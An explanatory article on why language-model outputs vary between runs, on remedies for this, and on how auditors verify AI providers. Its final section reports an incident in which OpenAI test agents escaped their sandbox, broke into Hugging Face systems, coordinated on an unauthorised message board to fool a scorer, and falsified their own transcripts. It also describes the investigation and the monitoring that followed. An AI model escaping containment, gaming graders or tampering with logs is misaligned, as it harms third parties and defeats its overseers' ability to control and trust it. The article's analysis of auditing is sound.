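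Near-ties between the two most probable tokens are rare, but a long answer is likely to contain some. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) examined 2.6 million token choices by three small models. In about 1 per cent of them, the leading token was no more than about 10 per cent more probable than the runner-up. If each token has a one in a thousand chance of changing, an answer of 1,000 tokens has about a 63 per cent chance of at least one change. Models that write long reasoning traces are therefore especially likely to give different text on a second run.

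One changed token also tends to lead to others. Gond and colleagues ran 350 requests one at a time and then again in batches. The two outputs for each request typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference they usually had little in common.

The rounding affects sampled text as well. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured how far token probabilities moved between runs in four models. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 moved noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 hardly moved. The softmax formula accounts for much of this. At temperature 1, a small change $\delta$ in a token's logit changes its probability $p$ by about

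$$p(1-p)\,\delta$$

which is 25 times larger at 0.5 than at 0.99. Fu and colleagues expect the effect on sampled text to be non-negligible, but it is probably small compared with that of sampling itself. If a probability drifts from 0.500 to 0.499, only about one draw in a thousand comes out differently.

### A thousand answers about Richard Feynman

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, at temperature zero. Each answer was 1,000 tokens long. The lab got 80 different answers, and the most common one came up only 78 times.

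All 1,000 answers were the same for the first 102 tokens, up to the physicist's place of birth. There, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Both are true, since Queens is part of New York City, so the answers still agreed in meaning at that point. When the lab repeated the experiment with software that always adds numbers in the same order, all 1,000 answers were identical.

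In other cases the variation affects whether the answer is right. According to *Stochastic CHAOS*, Atil and colleagues reported in 2024 that a model's accuracy on the same test could vary by double-digit percentages between runs at temperature zero. They also found that final answers, such as the letter chosen in a multiple-choice question, were often much more stable than the text around them.

Newer work gives somewhat smaller but still substantial figures. Cooper and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Yuan and colleagues tried 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. Accuracy on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition varied by up to 9 per cent, and the length of answers by up to 9,000 tokens. The test has only 30 problems, each worth more than three percentage points, so a few changed answers can cause a large swing. Accuracy on a longer test would probably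 vary less.

Cooper and colleagues ran experiments on models with three to eight billion weights. With ordinary software, the models produced different text on at least two types of GPU for 31 to 100 per cent of problems, depending on the model and the test. Even on a single type of GPU, up to 25 per cent of paired runs differed.

A test score from one run is therefore less exact than it looks. A hospital choosing between two models whose scores are three points apart should ask how much each score changes when the developers repeat the test, since the lower-scoring model might come out ahead next time.

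### Adding in the same order every time

The simplest way to stop batching from affecting the output is to handle one request at a time, but this makes a server far slower. Thinking Machines Lab keeps the batches and rewrites the kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation on the GPU. Its kernels are batch-invariant, meaning they add the numbers for a request in the same order whatever the batch size.

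The lab had to change only the three operations that add up long lists of numbers: matrix multiplication, normalization (which rescales the model's internal numbers), and attention (which lets the model use information from earlier tokens). Attention was the hardest to change. To process 1,000 earlier tokens, ordinary software might divide them into four groups of 250 on a quiet server and into fewer, larger groups on a busy one. The lab instead fixes the group size. With a size of 256, the tokens always form three full groups and one of 232, so the order of addition stays the same.

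The lab measured the slowdown on a much smaller model than the one in the Feynman experiment. The standard software completed 1,000 requests in 26 seconds. The first batch-invariant version took 55 seconds, and one with a better attention kernel took 42, about 60 per cent longer than the standard software. The lab hadn't tried hard to make it fast. SGLang later adopted the same approach, and Gond and colleagues found that its deterministic mode processed 24 to 36 per cent fewer tokens per second in their main tests.

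Gond and colleagues also found a case where the slowdown was greater. With 11 requests running together, SGLang normally generated 931 tokens per second. When one of the 11 needed a repeatable output, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and the rate fell to 415. They were promoting an alternative, so they had a reason to look for such cases, but a company that needs repeatable outputs only for occasional checks would face this problem.

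Batch-invariant kernels make greedy decoding bitwise deterministic, and sampling too if the server also fixes the seed. This holds only on the same type of GPU with the same software versions.

### Checking the tokens afterwards

The alternative, LLM-42, lets the server work at full speed and corrects the occasional token that batching has changed. For a request that needs a repeatable output, it works as follows:

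1. The server processes the prompt without mixing in other requests arbitrarily, which makes the first token repeatable.
2. It generates the next few dozen tokens in ordinary batches.
3. It runs the model over those tokens again, always in groups of the same size, so that the additions happen in a fixed order.
4. If the second calculation gives the same tokens, the server releases them to the user.
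5. If it doesn't, the server keeps the tokens before the first disagreement, replaces the one that differed, discards the rest and continues from there.

The server also replaces its stored intermediate numbers with those from the second calculation, since small rounding differences could otherwise affect later tokens. Checking is much faster than generating because the model can process many known tokens at once.

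More than half of the requests needed no correction. In the test where one request out of 11 needed a repeatable output, LLM-42 generated 911 tokens per second, about 2 per cent fewer than the ordinary software. When every request needed a repeatable output, it recomputed at most 11 per cent of the tokens. It was faster than SGLang's deterministic mode on seven of eight workloads, and 6 per cent slower on the other. These results come from one model with eight billion weights, and larger models spread over several GPUs may behave differently.

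LLM-42 also provides bitwise determinism, but only for requests that specify it. As Cooper and colleagues point out, it doesn't make outputs match across different types of GPU.

### Getting the same output from different GPUs

A model can give different outputs on newer GPUs even when its weights haven't changed. The standard software multiplies matrices in whichever way is fastest on each type of GPU, and the circuits that do most of the arithmetic round numbers differently from one GPU generation to the next.

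One earlier remedy, LayerCast, does the arithmetic with more digits, which makes changed tokens rare but can't rule them out. Cooper and colleagues estimate that cutting the rounding error to a tenth cuts the number of changed tokens only to about a tenth. Their own system, ReproFuse, makes the calculation identical across GPUs. It uses only basic operations that all of these GPUs must round in the same way, divides each sum according to the size of the matrices, and combines the partial totals in a fixed order.

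ReproFuse's matrix multiplications agreed to the last bit on three types of Nvidia GPU in all seven test cases. Cooper and colleagues also ran three models on four tests each. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the model produced the same text for every problem on all three GPUs. In the twelfth, the text for one problem differed on one GPU because of the attention step, which ReproFuse doesn't control, but the final answer was the same.

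ReproFuse ran between 1.17 and 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast, an earlier remedy, but repeatability still takes extra computing time. In tests of matrix multiplications alone, the strict arithmetic typically took 2.4 times as long as a less exact kind when generating tokens, and 5.6 times as long when processing prompts.

It guarantees bitwise-identical results across GPU types only for the matrix multiplications. In these tests, that was almost enough to make the whole output identical, but nobody has yet shown that it works on other manufacturers' chips.

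### Stability without identical text

None of these remedies is needed for distributional reproducibility, the requirement that the frequencies of different outputs stay the same. Ordinary sampling comes close to it as long as the model and its settings don't change. The bank can check this by repeating the runs. If it submits one application 200 times and gets 130 approvals, then repeats the test the following month and gets 126, the difference could easily be chance, but a drop to 60 would mean that something has changed.

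With bitwise determinism, an identical prompt always produces the same text, and so the same meaning. But the output may still differ if somebody adds a comma or puts an applicant's income before her debts, since even a small edit to the prompt can change a close decision.

Another way to make decisions more stable is to sample several answers and use the most common one. This method, known as self-consistency, also improves results on mathematics problems. Suppose a bank's model approves an application in 70 per cent of runs and refuses it in the rest, and that the runs are independent. Two single runs agree 58 per cent of the time. If each decision is instead the majority of five runs, two decisions agree about 73 per cent of the time. But the bank pays for five times as many runs, and if the more common decision is wrong, voting makes the mistake more frequent.

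### Changes outside the arithmetic

Every remedy so far depends on the model receiving the same input, and often it doesn't. The standard prompt for Meta's Llama 3.2 includes the current date, which users don't normally see. When Cooper and colleagues ran tests that continued past midnight, the change of date caused what looked like differences between GPUs in up to 37.6 per cent of the problems. They had to keep the date constant before they could measure anything else.

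Outputs are harder to repeat when an assistant searches the web. The search results become part of the prompt, so if a newspaper updates an article between two identical questions, the model receives two different inputs. Tools that look up a share price or read a user's calendar can change the input in the same way. Developers who want to rerun such a request have to save what the tools returned and give the model the saved copy.

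Companies may also replace a model without changing its name. *Stochastic CHAOS* notes that OpenAI lets developers set a seed and returns a "system fingerprint" to help them notice changes on its side, but promises only "mostly consistent" outputs. A new fingerprint doesn't show whether the change matters, but customers can find out by regularly submitting the same questions and comparing the results with earlier ones. Fu and colleagues mention research that compares outputs this way to detect whether a provider has switched to a cheaper version of a model.

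Sometimes the company itself doesn't know that anything has changed. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that made Claude's answers worse in August and September of that year:

- From 5 August, the system sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that engineers had set up for much longer prompts. This affected 0.8 per cent of requests at first and 16 per cent in the worst hour, after a routine change to how the company spread its traffic. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users had a much worse experience than others.
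- On 25 August, a wrong setting on some servers began to give high probabilities to tokens that should almost never appear. A user who asked a question in English might have found a Thai word in the middle of the answer.
- In late August, an update exposed a fault in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens. The shortcut sometimes gave completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and models. Engineers had noticed the most probable token disappearing in December 2024 and had added a workaround, which the update removed because they thought they had fixed the cause.

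Anthropic's usual tests didn't reveal the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The first complaints were also hard to distinguish from the normal variation in user feedback. Bitwise determinism might have helped, since engineers could have rerun old prompts and looked for any difference in the outputs. But Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip, so they would have needed separate reference answers for each. Determinism also wouldn't have prevented the faults, because a server can make the same mistake every time.

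A product can also get worse while the underlying service stays the same. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints from early 2026 to three changes that affected its programming assistant, Claude Code, and two related products. The company had resolved the problems by 20 April. The changes didn't affect the API, which other companies' software uses to access Claude, so a customer who tested only through the API would not have detected the problems.

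## Whether trust requires repeatable outputs

A customer who uses a large model through someone else's server can't see which model answers. The provider could save money by running a smaller one or by quantizing the weights (storing them with fewer digits), and most answers would look about the same. Some providers do serve something other than what they advertise, by design or by mistake. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites an audit in which Gao and colleagues found that a third of the Llama services they tested deviated from the reference weights. If a model always gave the same output for the same input, anyone with a copy of its weights could expose a substitution by running the same question on that copy and comparing the answers.

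### Checking an answer by rerunning it

Suppose a provider tells a bank which model, prompt, seed and settings produced a loan decision, and supplies a hash of the output. A hash is a short string computed from a text, and changing even one character of the text changes the hash. An auditor runs the same model with the same inputs and settings, then compares the new output's hash with the provider's. If they match, the output is the one the promised model gives. The auditor doesn't need to use statistics or trust the provider to be honest.

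This works for everyone only if the output is the same on every kind of machine, and rounding usually prevents that. Whole numbers avoid the problem because they add up to the same total in any order. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) describes software that runs models using only whole numbers. With it, a language model produced logits with the same hash on ARM and x86-64 chips, the two main families of ordinary processor. Switching to whole numbers can change a model's scores slightly. In one test, an image model's scores moved by up to 0.049, but it still marked exactly the same region of the picture. The reported speed gains are over the software's own slow version, so they don't show how much speed a provider would lose by adopting it.

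EigenCloud's *Deterministic Inference Is Here* reports that every hash matched in 10,000 runs of its commercial service, EigenAI, with about 1.8 per cent extra delay. These are the seller's own figures, and its tests across machines used a single type of GPU.

### Dunham's Determinism Thesis

In a preprint from March 2026, Dunham turns the case for rerunning into a claim about what trust requires, which he calls the Determinism Thesis. He gives the probability that verification fails as

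$$1 - 2^{-H}$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the output, a measure in bits of how uncertain it is. If the output never varies, $H$ is 0 and verification never fails. If "approve" and "refuse" are equally likely, $H$ is 1 and verification fails half the time. An honest provider reports "approve", the auditor's rerun gives "refuse", and the auditor can't tell this from cheating.

The formula follows from a simple calculation. If output $i$ has probability $p_i$, two independent runs agree with probability $\sum_i p_i^2$, so the formula is exact when

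$$H = -\log_2 \sum_i p_i^2$$

This is called collision entropy. It equals the more familiar Shannon entropy only when all the outputs are equally likely. If one output has a probability of 99 per cent and another 1 per cent, two runs disagree about 2 per cent of the time, but using Shannon entropy in the formula would give 5.4 per cent.

The problem is severe for long answers. In the Richard Feynman experiment, the most common answer came up 78 times in 1,000, so two runs would match at most about 8 per cent of the time. An auditor who compared hashes would have wrongly accused an honest provider more than nine times out of ten.

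But the formula gives the failure rate of only one kind of check. Getting from there to the repeatability condition takes two further premises:

1. Trust in an output is warranted only if someone can verify that the promised computation produced it.
2. The only way to verify this is to rerun the computation from the same input and compare the outputs exactly.

If "trustworthy" means "verifiable by rerunning", both premises are true by definition and the thesis is correct. But the thesis is then not about trust in the ordinary sense, which is reliance that leaves someone vulnerable. For ordinary trust, premise 1 is doubtful. A court can have good reason to rely on a fingerprint examiner even though nobody can rerun her judgement, and a hospital can have good reason to rely on a diagnostic service that it has itself tested thoroughly. The premise is more plausible when a provider has a motive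 to cheat and could switch models after the tests. Even then, the thesis also depends on premise 2, and engineers have found several other ways to check a provider.

### Recomputing an output from a complete record

The variation that users see doesn't have to prevent exact verification, as Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, demonstrates. Cankaya works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and is concerned with rival countries that agree to limit AI development but don't trust each other to comply. The tests used two popular programs for running language models, without changing them or turning on any deterministic mode. On Nvidia GPUs, repeated runs gave identical numbers to the last bit as long as five things stayed the same:

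- the type of GPU;
- the exact weights, including how many digits they keep;
- the way the work is divided among GPUs;
- the software versions;
- the batch size at each step.

GPUs of the same type rented from two companies also gave identical results. The one real exception was software that adds partial totals in whatever order the GPU finishes them. Cankaya found this method only in some of the code for models whose weights had been compressed to whole numbers.

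A provider can therefore record these conditions and let an auditor reproduce an answer exactly, even though a customer who resubmits the prompt may get a different one. Batch size is the only condition that changes from moment to moment, and recording it takes one number per step. For sampled answers, the provider must also record the seed and sampling settings.

The auditor doesn't need the same GPU either. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates the GPU's rounding on an ordinary processor. In one test, it reproduced all 71 million intermediate values from a stage of the model's calculation. The tests used a model with four billion weights. The program doesn't yet handle the mixture-of-experts design that most leading models use, in which each token passes through only some parts of the network, but Cankaya expects the method to carry over.

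Auditors also don't have to recheck everything. If a provider misreports a fraction $p$ of its records and the auditor checks $k$ of them at random, the chance of catching at least one false record is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With one false record in 1,000, checking 3,200 gives about a 96 per cent chance, however many billions of answers the provider produces.

Variation can even help an auditor detect cheating. A provider might secretly process extra requests alongside the ones it declares. Because batch size usually affects rounding, the extra requests would leave traces in the numbers computed for the declared answers. Batch-invariant kernels would make outputs more repeatable for customers, but they would also remove those traces and make this kind of cheating harder to detect.

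As a defender of the Determinism Thesis could point out, Cankaya's method still depends on repeatability, since the auditor gets the same output from the same complete record. But this requirement is much weaker than giving every user the same answer to the same prompt, and ordinary servers can meet it without slowing down. It also shifts the burden from the model to the provider's record-keeping.

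### Statistical checks

Auditors who can't reproduce an answer exactly can still check whether the differences are small enough to be caused by rounding. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) does this by fixing the random numbers. Many programs sample by adding a random number to each token's logit and choosing the token with the highest total. If the auditor knows the seed, both sides add the same random numbers, so any disagreement between honest runs must come from the logits.

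For each token, the auditor computes

$$\delta = (\ell_v + T g_v) - (\ell_c + T g_c)$$

Here $\ell$ is a token's logit, $g$ is its random number and $T$ is the temperature. The subscript $v$ marks the token the auditor's run would have chosen, and $c$ marks the one the provider reported. If the tokens are the same, $\delta$ is zero. Suppose the auditor's total is 3.412 for "approve" and 3.409 for "refer". A provider that reported "refer" may well have been honest, because rounding could easily account for a gap of 0.003. If it reported "refuse", with a total of 1.2, rounding would be unlikely to explain the gap of 2.212.

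More than 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly in honest runs. By averaging the gaps over 300 tokens, Karvonen and colleagues could distinguish a model with heavily compressed weights from the original almost perfectly. Detecting subtler changes typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

The method was less reliable when the auditor had to accept several types of GPU as legitimate. For one model, the simple average could no longer reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, though giving more weight to rare, large gaps fixed this. One widely used program also produced deviations about as large as those from a mild form of compression. Someone has to judge whether to count such a difference as harmless noise, because it can't be determined statistically.

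Other tests don't need the seed. *API-TAIL* (2026) uses one response per prompt and calculates how likely the claimed model would have been to produce it. *One Token Is Enough* relies on language models being bad at choosing at random. When asked for a random number, each model gives some numbers more often than others, and the frequencies of its one-token answers help to identify it. This test requires only distributional reproducibility.

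Passing a test provides only limited evidence about an AI service. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which examines companies that resell access to well-known models, found that what one of them sold as GPT-5 was statistically distinguishable from the official version. It warns that the same test can't certify a seller that passes, because the test covers only the sampled answers. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) adds that a service can switch software or numerical formats over time, so a result that was accurate when measured may not hold later.

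Rerunning has the advantage that it can check the one answer that matters to a particular person. A patient who wants to know whether the promised model produced her diagnosis learns little from an average over thousands of other answers. But a matching hash may not show which model ran, because a cheaper model could easily produce the same output if the whole output is a single word such as "refuse". The person would then have received the answer the promised model would have given, but the provider would have charged for work it didn't do.

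### Proof without access to the weights

An auditor needs a model's weights to rerun it, and many companies won't release them. A zero-knowledge proof lets outsiders confirm that a particular model produced an answer without seeing its weights or rerunning it. The company first publishes a commitment, a cryptographic fingerprint that fixes the weights without revealing them. It then attaches to each answer a mathematical proof that the committed weights produced that answer.

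Cankaya points out that these proofs require determinism. The calculation must follow exact rules, including rules for rounding, but it can include the random numbers used in sampling. Two customers who ask the same question could then get different answers, each with a valid proof. This requirement doesn't rescue the Determinism Thesis, because a proof shows that one run followed the rules, not that another run would give the same answer.

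For now, these proofs are too slow for practical use. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that needed 803 seconds to prove one step of a model with 13 billion weights. At that rate, proving an answer of 2,000 tokens would take about 18 days. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* treats such proofs as a tentative plan B, to use "if and when they mature". The proofs are a counterexample to premise 2 in principle, but a company that wants to check its provider this year would do better to use statistics or a complete record.

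### A system that repeats its mistakes

All these checks show which computation took place, but not whether its result is correct. A system whose outputs are always consistent can be worse than one whose outputs sometimes conflict.

Imagine two systems that sort loan applications into those to approve and those to refuse. System A is wrong about 5 per cent of applications and makes the same mistakes every time. System B is wrong in 2 per cent of runs, and its mistakes are independent, so being wrong once doesn't make it any likelier to be wrong about the same application again. The bank can run B three times and take the majority decision. If $e$ is the chance of an error in one run, the majority is wrong with probability

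$$3e^2(1-e) + e^3$$

For $e = 0.02$ this is about 0.12 per cent. Running A three times leaves its error rate at 5 per cent. If the repeatability condition were right, the bank could have good reason to trust A but never B, even though A makes about 40 times as many mistakes as the majority answer from B's three runs.

The advantage of voting depends heavily on independence, however. Real systems tend to find the same cases difficult. If a model never learned how to read a self-employed applicant's accounts, asking it three times won't help much. The following versions of B all have the same average error rate in single runs:

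| When B makes mistakes | Single run | Majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| In 2% of runs on every application | 2% | 0.12% |
| In 20% of runs on one application in 10 | 2% | 1.04% |
| In 80% of runs on one application in 40 | 2% | 2.24% |
| In every run on one application in 50 | 2% | 2% |

In the third version, voting makes matters worse because B is usually wrong about the hard cases. The bank can't tell from the average which version it has. It has to run the same applications several times and compare the results with the correct decisions. B is more accurate than A in every version, and in the last one it is also perfectly repeatable.

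Repeatability does have practical benefits. An engineer who hears about one of A's mistakes can reproduce it and check whether a repair worked. B, by contrast, gives rejected applicants a reason to keep trying. If each run has an independent 2 per cent chance of wrongly approving someone, an applicant who should be refused has about an 18 per cent chance of at least one approval in ten attempts. The bank could prevent this without making the model repeatable, by recording its first decision and returning it unless the facts change.

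### Disagreement as a warning

If B's errors are independent, the bank can also look for them by running B twice and sending an application to a loan officer whenever the two runs disagree. About 3.9 per cent of applications would go to the officer, and both runs would be wrong on only 0.04 per cent. Two runs of A would never disagree, so this check would catch none of A's mistakes.

When answers are sentences, the same meaning can appear in many wordings, and simply counting different texts would exaggerate the disagreement. In 2024, Farquhar and colleagues proposed measuring semantic entropy instead. Their method samples several answers to the same question and groups those that mean the same thing, treating two answers as equivalent if each implies the other. It then calculates the Shannon entropy of the groups:

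$$H = -\sum_c P(c)\log_2 P(c)$$

where $P(c)$ is the share of answers with meaning $c$. If ten sampled answers all say in different words that a bridge opened in 1932, the entropy is zero. If five say 1932, three say 1923 and two say 1930, it is about 1.5 bits, and the user has good reason to look the date up.

High semantic entropy suggests that the model is making up an answer, but low semantic entropy doesn't show that the answer is true. A model that learned a wrong date from its training data may repeat it in all ten samples. The method therefore helps detect mistakes that vary between samples but misses repeated ones, like those of a system like A. An operator who generates only one greedy answer loses this warning, but could show the user that answer and sample others in the background.

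### The case against deterministic answers

*Stochastic CHAOS* argues nearly the opposite of Dunham's thesis. It holds that a language model is a distribution over possible answers, and that reducing that distribution to one answer hides both what the model can do and how it can fail.

One of its experiments covers 17 models, including Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, all of which are now old. The researchers took four standard language tests, such as deciding whether a sentence is positive or whether two questions mean the same thing, and reworded the items in three ways without changing the correct answers. Each model answered every item once with greedy decoding and ten times with sampling, where the most common answer counted.

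The researchers measured robustness by dividing average accuracy on the reworded items by accuracy on the originals. For Claude, this ratio was between 0.85 and 0.91 with sampling and between 0.79 and 0.82 with greedy decoding. They report the same pattern for almost every model and test, and conclude that deterministic decoding underestimates how well models handle new wording.

But the experiment compares a vote among ten answers with a single answer, so it can't separate the effect of sampling from the effect of voting. A fairer comparison would also include the accuracy of a single sampled answer. If single samples did no better than greedy answers, the benefit would come from asking ten times, which takes ten times the computation.

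The ratio can also make a less accurate method look more robust. Suppose greedy decoding gets 90 per cent of the original items and 72 per cent of the reworded ones right, a ratio of 0.80. A method that scored 80 and 70 per cent would have a higher ratio, 0.875, despite being less accurate on both sets. This may not have happened here, but ruling it out would require the accuracies themselves.

A more basic problem is that *Stochastic CHAOS* includes the absence of sampling in its definition of bitwise determinism. Developers can have both varied and repeatable answers, though this definition makes the two look incompatible. With batch-invariant kernels, seeds 1 to 10 will produce ten different draws, and running them again tomorrow will produce the same ten. Researchers can study the variety, and anyone with the seeds can check their results. Much of the paper's case therefore applies to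 relying on a single greedy answer but not to seeded sampling. The paper accepts that deterministic modes are indispensable for debugging and for checking that an update hasn't broken anything.

Its warning that greedy decoding can hide unsafe answers is more convincing. If a model gives a dangerous answer to some prompt in 1 per cent of samples, ten samples would reveal it about 10 per cent of the time, and 300 samples about 95 per cent. A company that tests with greedy decoding and then sells a product that samples has not tested the system its customers will use. Using greedy decoding in the product would prevent the dangerous answer to that exact prompt, but a customer might still get it by phrasing the question differently.

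### A fixed process around a variable model

*LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (October 2026) proposes a "Deterministic Envelope", which puts the repeatable part outside the model. The model may work differently each time, but its result is only a draft until it passes an "exit check" with conditions people set beforehand.

Its main example is a programming assistant that has to make a payment system reject invalid IBANs, the international format for bank account numbers. The conditions include passing the existing tests, leaving other parts of the system alone and using only approved software libraries. The assistant can't edit the acceptance tests used to check its work. In the first of three imagined runs, it writes code that meets every condition, and the process accepts it. In the second, it uses a library that isn't on the approved list, and the process rejects the code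 even though it may work. In the third, it writes quite different code that behaves like the first, and the process accepts that too. The bank doesn't need the first and third programs to match line by line, because the differences don't affect anything that depends on them.

The conditions protect the bank only against problems that someone anticipated. Suppose nobody specified whether the system should accept an IBAN in lowercase letters. One run may produce code that accepts it and another may produce code that rejects it. Both would pass, so the variation would reach customers. Another condition would fix this, but people will probably add it only after somebody complains.

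The proposal therefore recommends leaving a model to work alone mainly where checking a result takes much less work than producing it. Code with a good set of tests qualifies, but a diagnosis that a doctor would have to work out again from the beginning doesn't. If the exit check includes human approval, it isn't fully deterministic either, since two reviewers may disagree about the same result. The exit check also can't undo anything the model has already done. If an assistant sends a payment halfway through its work, the process has to check that payment before it leaves the bank.

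## Audits, records and accountability without full transparency

An exit check is used to decide whether to accept a result, but after a bank has sent a payment or refused an applicant, someone may have to establish what happened and who should be held responsible. A system is auditable if an outsider has enough records and access to establish this and to test how the system behaves. The records and access needed depend on who the outsider is.

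### Three people with different needs

Suppose a bank's AI system refuses a loan to a woman with a steady income. She needs to know what counted against her, whether the bank had the right facts, and how to challenge the refusal.

An auditor needs to know how often the system is wrong and which applicants it gets wrong. The auditor can learn little about this from one loan refusal, and so needs thousands of past decisions, a record of who later repaid, and permission to submit fictitious applications.

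A regulator needs to know whether the bank broke the law and who was responsible. The answers may depend on who approved the system and what warnings they received, so a manager's emails could matter more than the model's weights. The regulator also needs the power to demand documents the bank would rather not hand over.

Meeting one of these needs can leave the others unmet. If the bank published the weights, the auditor could test the model more thoroughly. But the applicant would learn nothing from them, and the regulator still wouldn't know whether a manager had ignored a warning. A letter telling the applicant that her debts were too high might be all she needs, but it would be almost useless to the auditor.

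### Logs and replay

A log is a record of events that software writes as they happen. Suppose the bank's log includes the application, the prompt, the model version, the output and the name of the employee who approved it. Anyone who reads the log can see that the system refused the applicant on Tuesday after receiving an income figure that was two years out of date. The system doesn't have to be deterministic for this, because readers can look up the original output instead of generating it again.

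The log can't show whether the correct income would have changed the decision. To find out, somebody has to run the model again with the correct figure. If the model rejects the original application in 90 runs out of 100 and the corrected one in 15, the mistake is probably why she was refused the loan. A deterministic system has an advantage here, because one run of the corrected application would give a definite answer. But rerunning the original application would only reproduce the refusal already in the log.

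Replay also requires that the model still exists and that the investigator is allowed to use it. Logs may be incomplete or altered. Problems with both replay and logs arose in the largest investigation of AI agents so far.

### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, during an internal test of hacking ability, AI agents at OpenAI escaped the environment that was supposed to isolate them and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials on 20 July among files that the agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its own investigation had found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. The companies could therefore connect the two incidents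 by comparing records, without rerunning any agents.

OpenAI then let in three outside investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe what they found in six days at OpenAI's offices. They had:

- about 1.2 million entries from an unauthorised message board that the agents had set up;
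- about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents did, including their raw reasoning traces;
- conversations with nine OpenAI researchers;
- about $400,000 worth of access to GPT-5.6 Sol, which they used to analyse the data.

They couldn't query the internal research model responsible for most of the attack because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. They also couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, but they could ask for more data and received some.

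These records were enough to establish the main facts. Around 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so they could fool it. Many recognised in their reasoning that the attack was out of bounds. Reasoning traces can misrepresent why an agent acted, but here the agents' messages and actions also support this account of their aims.

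The investigators also tested whether the record was complete. OpenAI had first given them about 285 transcripts that it had selected. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and searched those transcripts for the agent that had written each one. The results suggested that the transcripts covered only a minority of the activity related to the attack, and OpenAI estimated the share at roughly 30 per cent in its own larger check. After OpenAI supplied a much larger set, the investigators repeated the test and found the writers of all but one of the 100 messages.

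Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in the final set produced well over 95 per cent of the activity on the board. With one miss in 100, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the missing share is about 4.7 per cent, so the sample supports "over 95 per cent" more firmly than "well over". The test is valuable because it doesn't depend on trusting OpenAI's selection of transcripts, but it requires the message board to be intact, and the investigators couldn't completely rule out that agents had edited it.

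### What stayed uncertain

Some of the transcripts were inaccurate because the agents had tampered with them. Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7 per cent. The falsifications they found were small experiments and easy to spot, but they may have missed subtler ones. OpenAI's report says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both statements could be true if those logs are separate from the transcripts that the investigators received. Wijk and colleagues hadn't seen OpenAI's report before they published their own, and checking its claims was outside their remit.

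Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, even though some of the attacking agents had been running on that model. The model made mistakes that they didn't notice for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. They couldn't rule out that it had deliberately misled them. They say they couldn't have done the work in the time available without it.

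The investigation was also limited in scope. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the outside investigators to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. Wijk and colleagues give the formal start date as 26 June but say almost all their data came from 7 July or later. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded questions about how the behaviour arose in training, whether the safeguards were effective and how well the company responded.

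A regulator would probably start with those questions. For now, the main source on them is OpenAI's own report, which contains some damaging information. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual network activity. Staff traced the activity to agents in the same kind of test, which were already using an improvised message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.

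### Testing what would have prevented it

OpenAI's records suggest that agents went looking for ways to cheat because their tasks were impossible. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 (22 per cent) had never been solved by any model, but these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. However, OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer they worked, and hard tasks take longer. Researchers could separate the two effects by giving similar agents solvable and impossible tasks with the same time limit.

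After the incident, OpenAI ran new experiments to see whether the safeguards in its products would have helped, measuring how often a model attacked systems outside its task. In preliminary results, adding the standing instructions and supporting software from its coding product cut the rate to less than 1 per cent of its original level. The comparison didn't require any two runs to match, because only the frequency of attacks mattered. But cutting 700 attackers a hundredfold would still leave seven, which might be enough to do damage.

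OpenAI also ran newer monitoring software over records of the incident. The company says its current monitor of reasoning traces would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This kind of check needs only a good log, because it reruns the monitor and not the agents. It is optimistic, though, because OpenAI now knows what kind of behaviour to look for. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and in June the staff saw one and let the test continue.

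Neither experiment shows how the agents came to behave this way. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal that investigators try to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's planned fixes would work. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months. OpenAI had good reason to lock its research model away, but a developer that does this should keep a copy that approved investigators can run in a secure environment, because they can't test why the model acted as it did just by reading records of its actions.

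### Levels of access

Auditors often get much less than the Hugging Face investigators did. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish four main kinds of access:

| Access | What the auditor can do |
|---|---|
| Black-box | Send the system inputs and read its outputs |
| Grey-box | Also see some internal information, such as token probabilities |
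| White-box | Examine the weights and internal activity, and retrain the model |
| Outside-the-box | Study the code, training data, documents and the company's own test results |

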